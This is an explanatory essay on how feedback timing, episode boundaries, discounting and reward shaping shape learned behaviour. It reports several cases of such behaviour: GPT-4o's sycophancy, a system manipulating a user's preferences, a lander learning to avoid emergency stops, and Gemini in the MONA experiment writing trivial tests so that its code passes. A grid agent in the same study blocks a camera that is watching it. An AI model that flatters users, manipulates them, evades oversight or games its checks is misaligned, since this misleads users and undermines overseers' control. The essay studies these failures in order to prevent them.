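On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model it was then using in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

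OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update, giving more weight to the users' reactions.

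The training reward and the user trial both recorded how people felt about the model at the time, so both largely missed effects that appeared later. Someone who asks whether to quit a job and is told that quitting would be brave may well click thumbs-up that evening and regret quitting months later. A trial based on such clicks would count the advice as a success.

It is less clear how much the short window contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, had made several changes at once, and did not report results for a version of the model without the thumbs reward. A thumbs-up is also a poor measure of good advice even when given later, because people can keep liking a flatterer for years.

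### Ratings before and after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed the timing of feedback. In their main task, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer might need a television with 8K resolution when none of the three has it.

The researchers used a larger language model to play the customer and judge the chatbots. For one version of the chatbot, the simulated customer compared two conversations without learning how the purchase turned out. For the other, the customer first learned whether the product met the requirement. The second method is called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). Each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

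Liang and colleagues also scored the customer's decision. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the version trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

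Then 200 people tried the two kinds of chatbot in ten shopping scenarios. They rated the service out of 5 after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether their product was suitable.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

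Immediate ratings are a risky target because, as the first row shows, they barely distinguish a chatbot that misleads most of its customers from one that usually helps them.

The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate to be useful. The program that predicts them isn't given the chatbot's sales talk, so the chatbot can't get a more favorable prediction by raising the customer's hopes. A rater who gives immediate feedback has to imagine the outcome, and the chatbot can influence what they imagine.

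Training on hindsight also helped outside shopping. On a standard set of tests for false statements, the original model averaged 0.44, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight.

Still, the task suits the method unusually well, because the outcome is immediate and one fact settles whether the purchase was good. Advice about a career or an illness has effects that unfold over years, and Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough for processes with many stages. In the trial with people, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot would not have been rated lower for talking someone out of a good purchase. Participants were also shopping to meet requirements set by the researchers, and had less at stake than real customers.

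### Do people add up what they see?

When developers train robots or game-playing agents, they often ask people to compare short clips of behaviour. The usual method assumes that a person's preference depends on the sum of the rewards in each clip. If the sums are R₁ and R₂, the chance of preferring the first clip is

1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)))

The clip is therefore a window, and the method assumes a sum as the rater's aggregation rule.

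*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the other, a car about to crash escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −1 for a scrape and −100 for a crash. The rewards sum to 0 in the first clip and −1 in the second, so the formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer the first clip, in which the car is about to crash.

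Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

where V is the total future reward that perfect behaviour could earn from a given position. The first car starts safe, with V = 0, and ends with V = −100, so its regret is 100. The second starts where the best possible result is a scrape, with V = −1. It takes the scrape and ends safe, so its regret is zero. The formula now includes the crash, even though it happens after the clip ends.

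Knox and colleagues collected real preferences in a grid-based game. Regret predicted these preferences better than summed reward did, and agents trained on the regret model behaved more as people wanted. They also proved that the sum model can fail to recover the right goal even from unlimited data, for instance in tasks that vary in length. If two clips each last ten steps, adding 2 to the reward for every step adds 20 to both sums and leaves the comparison unchanged. Preferences between such clips therefore cannot be used to tell whether the reward per step is -1 or +1, yet an agent will hurry to finish in the first case and delay finishing in the second.

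People also don't judge an experience by summing its moments. In a 1993 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. Most chose to repeat the longer trial. They seem to have judged each trial mainly by its worst and final moments and largely ignored its length, which is known as duration neglect. A program that assumed they were summing would have to assign a positive value to the extra 30 seconds of pain, and might then cause more pain of that kind.

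These two departures call for different responses. The person who dislikes the car heading for the wall is right about what matters, so the developer should change the formula. The person who picks the longer trial may be making a mistake, so a developer might prefer to collect ratings during the experience. A third option, studied in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), is to change how people judge.

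For language models, the choice between sums and regret often makes no difference. If two complete answers start from the same prompt and nothing follows them, they have the same V(start) and a V(end) of zero, so the two formulas rank them the same way. The formulas differ when someone rates part of a longer task, such as the first hour of a coding agent's work. An agent that skipped writing tests to get ahead might look better at that point than one that wrote them.

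### Preferences that change while the system waits

People judge a product better in hindsight than in advance only if they still want the same things. A television does not change whether its buyer wants 8K resolution, but a system that someone talks to every day may change what that person wants. If it does, their later ratings will reflect preferences that the system influenced.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this with an imaginary user called Bob. He doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and values the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at +100. Showing him none earns the system 0. Showing him one at every step earns −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur therefore does best by converting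 him if it counts three or more steps.

Lengthening the window makes manipulation profitable here, but it has the opposite effect on clickbait, which attracts a click today and costs trust later. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no window length removes every incentive to influence people. (How far ahead training looks is a further setting, and it can hide or expose such incentives in recommender systems.)

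They compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count. Three of them differ simply in when they take Bob's view:

- Counting each moment by his preferences at that moment rewards converting him, provided there is enough time.
- Counting everything by his final preferences rewards converting him even if there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to standard RLHF, in which people judge an answer after reading it and the answer may have persuaded them.
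- Counting everything by his initial preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it rewards keeping him one, even if he later changes his mind.

One of their own proposals would allow only behaviour that every possible version of the person would prefer to the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, this permits only doing nothing. The other objectives either risk harmful influence or are too cautious to be of much use. A rule against all change would also be wrong, because some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, are meant to influence people.

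### What waiting costs

Developers also have practical reasons to prefer short windows. Each of Google's three-month advertising studies produced a single data point for predicting long-term effects, so the resulting dataset was very small.

Long-term effects are small at first. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week experiment captures about 28% of it. Detecting an effect that small as reliably as the full one would take about 13 times as many users.

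Measures closer to what people ultimately care about are often noisier still. According to an internal Facebook document that Cunningham and colleagues quote, sentiment measures are "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after a major change to its ranking, it found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. The change may have done no harm, or the survey may have failed to detect it.

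Companies therefore try to predict the long-term result from short-term measures. Experts at the workshop agreed that the short-term version of the same measure is often hard to improve on as a predictor. Predictions from ordinary usage records are riskier, because people with more free time use a service more both now and later, whatever the service does. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, several such methods gave biased estimates, and some had the wrong sign. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, if only to check whether the short-term measure can be trusted.

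It is difficult to check whether thumbs-up ratings predict later satisfaction when a product changes quickly. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year of its launch. At that pace, the company would replace the tested model at least twice before a six-month trial ended. The results could apply to the current model only if the link between ratings and later satisfaction stayed the same from one version to the next.

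## How the end of an episode changes the reward

In reinforcement learning, the end of an episode can stop later consequences from counting, just as the close of a feedback window does, depending on how the training program records the last step. An episode terminates when the task itself ends, for instance because a robot falls over. It is truncated when something outside the task, usually a step limit, cuts it off. The simulation stops in both cases, so a programmer can easily treat them as the same event.

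### Two targets for the same step

Many learning algorithms keep an estimate, V(s), of the discounted reward still to come from each state s. After a step that earns a reward r and leads to a new state s′, they move V(s) towards a target:

- r, if the episode terminated, because there is nothing left to earn
- r + γV(s′), if the episode continues or a time limit cut it off.

The second formula uses one estimate to improve another, which researchers call bootstrapping.

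Suppose a simulated robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the robot has learned to balance indefinitely. Its discounted return is then 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. If a time limit stops the run, the correct target for the last step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the program treats the time limit as a true end of the episode, the target is 1, the same as if the robot had fallen.

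The robot usually can't observe the clock, so the same upright posture gets a high target on most visits and a target of 1 on a few, and the value estimate settles in between. If the robot holds one posture throughout every 100-step episode, one visit in 100 ends the episode. The estimate then satisfies V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, which gives about 50, half the true value.

### What time limits did to trained agents

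*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) compared three agents in a small grid. Reaching one corner earned a reward of 50, and reaching the opposite corner earned 20. Each move had a penalty of 1, staying put had none, and an episode lasted at most three steps.

- The standard agent treated the time limit as a true end but had no information about the time left. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time and lost a point for every move.
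- The time-aware agent kept separate estimates for each number of remaining steps. It headed for the nearest goal if there was time and otherwise stayed put.
- The third agent treated the limit as a cut-off and bootstrapped from the last state. It always headed for the corner worth 50.

The rewards were identical. The time-aware policy is best if the task lasts three steps, and the third agent's policy is best if the three steps are a sample of a longer task. The standard agent's policy is not best in either case.

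Pardo and colleagues then ran experiments on simulated robots. The usual software for these tasks stopped each episode at a preset limit, and by default the learning algorithm treated this as a true end. Bootstrapping at the limit clearly improved performance in two walking and hopping tasks. A one-legged robot trained in episodes of a few hundred steps could keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, the agent controlled a ball to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target. In 1,000-step tests, the agent that bootstrapped reached far more targets than the standard agent.

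The correction also changed the explanation of an earlier result. Zhang and Sutton reported in 2017 that storing too much past experience for training could badly hurt an agent's learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this in one of the same tasks, then found that the size of the store hardly mattered once they bootstrapped at the time limit. The harm had come largely from treating the time limit as a true end of the episode.

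Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, got similar improvements with a different algorithm, averaging ten runs per setting. The gains were largest for two simulated animals whose runs often reached the limit. Reda and colleagues noted that researchers often overlooked this detail or did not report it.

The software was part of the cause. OpenAI Gym, for years the standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated tasks, did not clearly separate the two kinds of ending. Its successor, Gymnasium, does (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), but whoever writes the learning algorithm still has to use the distinction correctly.

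### Where the error still occurs

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping when an episode reaches a time limit, but not when it truly ends, as standard practice for one large family of algorithms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between time limits and true ends "the most consequential implementation detail".

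The opposite mistake is to bootstrap past a true end, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the most frequent one-line error in computing returns. The target then includes estimated future reward that the fallen robot will never receive. The program still runs but learns less well, so the book supplies a short check that the target for every terminal step equals that step's reward.

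The end of a batch is a third boundary that can be confused with these two. Training programs often collect a fixed number of steps before each update, so a batch can stop in the middle of an episode. *rl-triton* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, handles the end of a batch separately because the episode has not ended there.

Some researchers avoid the problem by continuing runs past the nominal limit. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a formula for how long to continue. If no reward exceeds 1, the missing part of the return after k extra steps is at most γᵏ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, it takes 459 extra steps to bring that bound below 1.

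The harder cases are events that look like true ends. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study robots whose supervisor presses an emergency stop when they behave unacceptably. Recording the stop as the end of the task can act as a penalty that does not appear in the reward function, even though it seems the natural way to record it. To test this, they took a simulated lunar lander that already had a policy and trained it further with the penalty for being stopped set to zero, which should have left the policy alone. The lander learned to avoid stops anyway, and its success rate at landing collapsed. Each stop had cut off all the reward the lander could have received afterwards, and this loss outweighed the part of the objective meant to keep it close to its original policy.

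Pronovost and colleagues instead record a stop as a truncation, so the estimated value of the next state still counts. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on agile driving, shows that if a collision ends the episode, the learned value covers only the time up to the first crash, although a car that has touched a barrier can often keep driving.

Cutting runs short can also distort which actions get credit. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment with language-model agents in which researchers took successful runs of up to ten turns and cut some off at the third. The more runs they cut, the less credit training gave to early exploratory actions. Length limits on single answers can do more harm. In a run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer before the program could score it. These recent works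 show the error is still easy to make, but none measures how common it is.

### Penalties that reward quitting and bonuses that reward stalling

An agent that can influence when an episode ends can also influence how many rewards it collects, even if every ending is correctly labelled. Adding a constant to the reward for every step makes no difference when all runs are equally long, as with the ten-step clips in the previous section. If the agent can change the length, the constant may affect its behaviour more than the task does.

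In this invented example, a robot can take 20 steps to reach a goal worth 10, fall over on the first step and end the episode, or stand still until the limit of 1,000 steps. The best option in each row is in bold.

| Reward per step | Fall at once | Reach the goal | Stand still |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | **−1** | −10 | −1,000 |
| 0 | 0 | **10** | 0 |
| +1 | 1 | 30 | **1,000** |

A designer might add the penalty to make the robot hurry or the bonus to keep it from falling. Reaching the goal remains the best option only if the penalty is below about 0.53 per step or the bonus below about 0.01. The bonus has to be so small because a robot that stands still collects it for 1,000 steps. With a limit of 100 steps, reaching the goal would still be best with a bonus of up to 0.125. Changing the time limit, perhaps just to speed up training, can therefore change which behaviour is best.

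Reda and colleagues observed stalling in a simulated two-legged walker. They trained it with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 for each step without a fall, then tested it without the bonus. The default value of 1 worked best by a wide margin. With a bonus of 5, the walker balanced but never stepped forward. With no bonus, it tended to fall forward, because a basic walking gait was too hard to discover. So a survival bonus can be necessary for learning but harmful if it is too large. Pardo and colleagues also saw stalling in a hopping robot that trained without discounting and learned to stay in place and collect the bonus.

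*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes the opposite behaviour in agents that learn by imitating an expert. One popular method gives mostly negative rewards at the start of training, when the agent's behaviour is easy to tell apart from the expert's. Agents trained this way often end the episode early to avoid further penalties, without learning the task.

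### Extra rewards that are supposed to cancel out

Designers often add rewards during a task to guide learning, a practice called reward shaping. A robot rewarded only at a distant goal may never reach it by chance, so the designer also rewards progress. Shaping can go wrong even when an episode doesn't end early. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained to ride a bicycle to a goal. It received a reward for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles.

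Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving away now costs roughly what moving closer earned, so riding in circles gains nothing. Over three steps, with later rewards discounted as usual, the extras add up to

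[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. After N steps,

shaped return = true return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot change its starting state, so Φ(s₀) lowers every policy's return equally. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that γᴺΦ(s_N) approaches zero if the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded. The best policy is then the same with and without the added rewards. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the original reward, can change the best policy in some tasks.

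After adding a state's potential to the reward, potential-based shaping subtracts it on the next step, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. No step follows the last state, so γᴺΦ(s_N) is left over when an episode ends. This is a problem because the agent's actions determine which state is last. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible goals, each one step from a starting state whose potential is 0. The totals below use γ = 0.99.

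| | True reward | Potential | Shaped return | Shaped return with final potential set to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 + 990 = 990 | 0 |
| Goal 2 | 100 | 10 | 100 + 9.9 = 109.9 | 100 |

The true reward favours goal 2, but the shaped return favours goal 1 by a factor of nine. With these potentials, the ranking is wrong for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

Lengthening an episode reduces the leftover's value at the start of the episode, but not near the end. A final potential of 1,000 is worth 366 at the start of a 100-step episode and about 0.04 at the start of a 1,000-step one. Ten steps before the end of either episode, it is worth about 904, so it can dominate the agent's last few choices.

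A per-step bonus is a special case of potential-based shaping. If every state has the potential −c/(1 − γ), each step earns an extra c. This doesn't change the optimal policy in an endless task, but with c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the final state of an episode has a potential of −100, which amounts to a large penalty for finishing.

Grześ's remedy is to set the potential of the last state to zero. He had earlier suggested removing the extra reward for the final step, but that leaves the potential of the second-last state uncancelled. The remedy also applies to episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps, where almost any state might be the last. A state can have zero potential in a run that stops there and keep its usual potential in other runs.

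At a time limit, the right choice depends on the target. Setting the potential to zero is correct if the return stops at the limit. If the algorithm bootstraps there, it should keep the usual potential. The shaped value of the next state is V(s′) − Φ(s′), so the target already subtracts the potential that the last step added:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = r − Φ(s) + γV(s′)

Setting Φ(s′) to zero only in the extra reward would leave an error of −γΦ(s′), so a programmer who corrects the handling of time limits may also have to change the shaping code.

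Recent methods learn the potential from data or get it from another model. A learned potential is not necessarily zero at the end of an episode, so *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that designers must explicitly make it zero there. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) lists this as the only requirement on the potential when episodes are finite.

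Some researchers accept the leftover on purpose. If only the goal earns a reward and the final potential is zero, every run that misses the goal has the same return, however close it came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps non-zero final potentials, which speeds up learning but gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. This is reasonable if the designers know they are making this trade and check the trained policy against the true reward.

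### Learned rewards that depend on episode length

A reward function learned from examples can also favour long or short episodes, even if nobody chose a bonus or penalty. In the imitation methods that Kostrikov and colleagues examined, a classifier estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent earns more for steps that look like the expert's. One common formula, −log(1 − D), never gives a negative reward, while another, log D, never gives a positive one. The reward is implicitly zero after the episode ends, so the first formula can favour long episodes because zero is its worst possible reward, and the second can favour short ones because zero is its best.

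Kostrikov and colleagues work through a task with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. Under the first formula, moving from 1 to 2 earns about 0.30, reaching the goal earns 0.48, and going back earns nothing because the expert never did it. With γ at 0.99, the expert's return is 0.77 and the looping agent's is 1.06, so an agent that maximizes this reward will not copy the expert, even though the classifier is working as intended.

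The same bias can make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the classifier with an untrained one that gave 0.5 for every step, so the agent earned the same positive reward whatever it did. This agent still reached about a third of the expert's score on the one-legged hopping task, because that task at first mostly rewards staying upright. But in two robot-arm tasks that required speed, the positive formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

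One solution is to also learn a reward for the state after the episode ends. The classifier is trained on expert runs that finish at the goal, so it can reward having finished. With this change, a robot arm quickly learned from human demonstrations.

According to the documentation of imitation, an open-source library of such methods, this doesn't fully solve the problem. Someone has to design the rule for when an episode ends, and that rule contains a lot of information about the goal. In two standard test tasks, balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill, an algorithm needs to learn only whether the reward per step is positive or negative. A good score on these tasks is weak evidence that it could learn a goal from people in a task without such a hint.

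By default, the library therefore does not allow training on episodes of varying length for its three affected algorithms, including one that learns from human preferences. Users can override this restriction, which may be sensible, according to the documentation, when a complex task has a simple ending condition, such as a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube without falling over. A fixed length removes the hint, but the designers still have to choose the length.

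### When the deadline is real

Treating a time limit as a true end is correct if nothing after it matters. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a set number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent should drive for those laps alone, even if it would crash just after the line. Treating the finish as a truncation instead teaches the agent to drive as though the race continued, which is safer but slower.

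An agent with a real deadline also needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump into a trap. Jumping earns 1, and the agent loses 1 for each further step in the trap. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step, but an agent that doesn't know how much time is left cannot learn it. In another of their tasks, a car stuck in a queue could overtake, with a 10% risk of a collision each time. An agent that knew the time left learned to adjust how often it overtook.

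An agent that knows the deadline can also learn behaviour that would fail if the task continued. When the hopping robot knew the time left, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain a little distance. This is a good strategy if the goal is distance at the deadline, but not if the limit was there only to make training convenient, because the robot would then fall every few hundred steps.

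The simulation ends at the finish line, so the simulated racing car isn't penalized for a crash that would happen just after it, but a real team would have to pay for the damage. For a real race, the designers could still time the car to the finish line but continue the episode until it has stopped, with a penalty for any crash.

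## How far ahead training looks

A time limit excludes rewards after a certain point, while a discount factor gradually reduces the weight of later rewards. Designers usually set both in steps, so the amount of real time covered also depends on how long a step lasts. An engineer may have chosen the step length for an unrelated reason, such as the speed of the hardware.

### Steps and seconds

The balancing robot that earned 1 on every step had a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. Researchers often treat this number as the agent's horizon, here 100 steps. Rewards after that still count, but they make up only 37% of the return in this example.

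If a game-playing agent makes 60 decisions a second, 100 steps last 1.7 seconds. If it holds each action for four frames, it makes 15 decisions a second and 100 steps last 6.7 seconds. Suppose the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step and can take a reward of 1 now or wait two seconds for a reward of 2. At 60 decisions a second, the later reward is worth 2 × 0.99¹²⁰ = 0.60, so the agent does better to take the 1. At 15, it is worth 2 × 0.99³⁰ = 1.48, so waiting is better. Holding each action longer to save computing time would therefore reverse the agent's choice.

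To keep the original horizon, each long step has to discount as much as four short ones did. The factor becomes 0.99⁴, or about 0.961, which gives a horizon of about 25 steps. At 15 decisions a second, 25 steps again last 1.7 seconds.

It is safer to choose a discount factor per second and convert it to a per-step factor. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that acts every 30 milliseconds, where a factor of 0.5 per second becomes about 0.98 per step. Rewards given at every step need converting too. A penalty of 0.01 per step adds up to 0.6 per second at 60 decisions per second but only 0.15 at 15, so the agent has less incentive to finish quickly at the lower rate.

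Other researchers had already recommended both conversions. De Asis and Sutton found a smaller error that remains after them. The reward for a step normally arrives at the end of the step, together with the next observation, but the usual return starts discounting only after the first reward. If R₁ and R₂ are the rewards per second and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the lengths of the steps in seconds, the two versions are

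- usual return: R₁Δ₁ + γ^(Δ₁) × R₂Δ₂ + …
- corrected return: γ^(Δ₁) × R₁Δ₁ + γ^(Δ₁ + Δ₂) × R₂Δ₂ + …

When all steps are equally long, the correction multiplies every return by the same number, so the best policy stays the same. It matters when step lengths vary. With a factor of 0.25 per second, a reward at the end of a 40-millisecond step should have a weight of 0.95. If a communication failure stretches the step to a full second, the weight should be 0.25. The usual return gives both a weight of 1, so an action gets full credit for whatever the robot measures after the delay. (Semi-Markov models avoid this only if the system records when each reward arrived within the step.)

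De Asis and Sutton tested the correction on a simulated robot joint that had to reach a target position. Its steps lasted about 40, 80 or 120 milliseconds, with some random variation and a 1% chance of a step of about a second. Over 100 runs per setting, with the learning rate tuned for each version, the corrected return never did worse than the uncorrected one and sometimes did much better. The advantage grew as the steps got longer.

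### Objectives with different discount rates

A single discount factor can also be wrong for part of a reward. Some goals lose most of their value if they come late, while others hardly lose any. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates the problem with an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play earns 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5. Work earns 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Valuing each objective with its own factor and adding the results gives

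| Plan | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | **3.20** |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But on the next step, the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again and plans to work later. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Adding the two rewards and using one discount factor for both would not help. Play would earn 0.5 a step and work 0.3, so the agent would play forever whatever the factor.

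Pitis proves that the problem is general. The proof requires the combined preferences to satisfy four conditions:

- They follow the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty.
- The agent's plan for tomorrow matches what it will prefer tomorrow.
- If every objective is indifferent between two options, so is the combination.
- The combination works for any set of objectives, and each objective has some influence.

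No combination can satisfy all four if the objectives may have different discount rates. If two policies are equally good for the play objective, only the work objective distinguishes them, so the combination has to use work's discount rate. By the same argument, if two policies are equally good for work, the combination has to use play's discount rate, and it can't use both when they differ.

An ordinary reward depends only on the current state and action. Letting it also depend on the past solves this problem and requires one extra number per objective, a weight. Each weight starts at 1, and the agent multiplies it by that objective's discount factor after every step. After one step of play, the weight is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing again before starting work is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while working is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts work as planned.

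This makes the agent consistent by binding it to the preferences it had on the first step, which is a drawback if preferences change. Pitis therefore suggests letting the old weights fade. In one example, the agent gradually comes to value playing once every ten steps. With permanent weights, it plays once and then works forever. With weights that fade by a tenth at each step, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays once every ten steps. This lowers the value of the plan on the first step only from 3.20 to about 3.11.

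Developers who add up reward terms rarely ask whether the terms should share a discount rate. Pitis gives the example of a household robot that serves a couple, Alice and Bob, who may not be equally patient.

### Which strategies a horizon reinforces

A strategy that gives up reward c now and gains reward g after k steps raises the return only if γᵏ × g is greater than c, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose a coding agent can give up 0.2 of reward now for a reward of 1 in 20 steps. With γ at 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.12 now, so training discourages the strategy. With γ at 0.99, it is worth 0.82, so training reinforces the strategy. The threshold between the two outcomes is a γ of about 0.92.

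This calculation is the same whether the agent spends its early steps designing the program carefully or disabling a check that would have caught its mistakes. A short horizon discourages both, although the designers want to discourage only the second.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to separate them. They target multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. Such strategies can be hard for people to recognise because each step may look harmless and early steps can interfere with how people judge later ones.

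The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Training is myopic, meaning that it reinforces each action only for its immediate reward. Foresight comes from an overseer, who adds a reward for actions that seem likely to be useful later. In state s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward from the task and r_A is the overseer's approval. No later reward appears in the formula, so this is equivalent to a discount factor of zero. The approval is a form of reward shaping, but here it has to supply all the foresight.

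Myopic training can still produce long-term plans. If the approval equalled the value of the next state under the best possible policy, the agent would learn that policy. If the approval equalled the next state's value under an expert's policy, the agent would do at least as well as the expert, because in every state it would choose the best action assuming the expert acted from then on.

### What the incentive theorem covers

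The paper's main theorem concerns control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling it. In a causal diagram, this requires a path from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in the objective.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has a control incentive over all states and rewards from the present to the end of the episode, while under MONA its control incentive covers only the immediate state, reward and approval. The proof is that MONA's objective excludes later rewards, so no path through a later state leads to anything the objective includes.

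The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. The theorem also doesn't determine what the agent will do. It might carry out a multi-step hack because the first step happens to score well immediately, or because it learned to do so in earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than ones that training actively searches for. This seems right, but it is an argument from plausibility.

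### Writing tests and blocking a camera

In one experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. Gemini then wrote the code and received a reward for the share of its own tests that the code passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers judged the code with better tests that were not used in training.

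The researchers trained the model ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same rewards. The score for the tests served as the approval. The only difference was that ordinary training let the reward for the code reinforce how the model had written the tests.

After about 500 training steps, the model trained normally had begun to write the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on the better tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

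Because the rewards were identical, the comparison isolates the effect of the horizon unusually well. However, the set-up was somewhat artificial: Gemini could already solve these problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected what it explored. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up post by the same team, reports that the model seldom tried to hack in early versions of the task, and that both methods learned safe behaviour in those versions.

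The other relevant experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The designers wanted it to push in one box. An episode ended after 50 steps or when the camera detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera's view with a box and then push in both.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that did the task as intended, then varied the agent's horizon, the number of steps ahead it optimized. The agent behaved as intended with a horizon of one step but increasingly blocked the camera as the horizon grew. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking.

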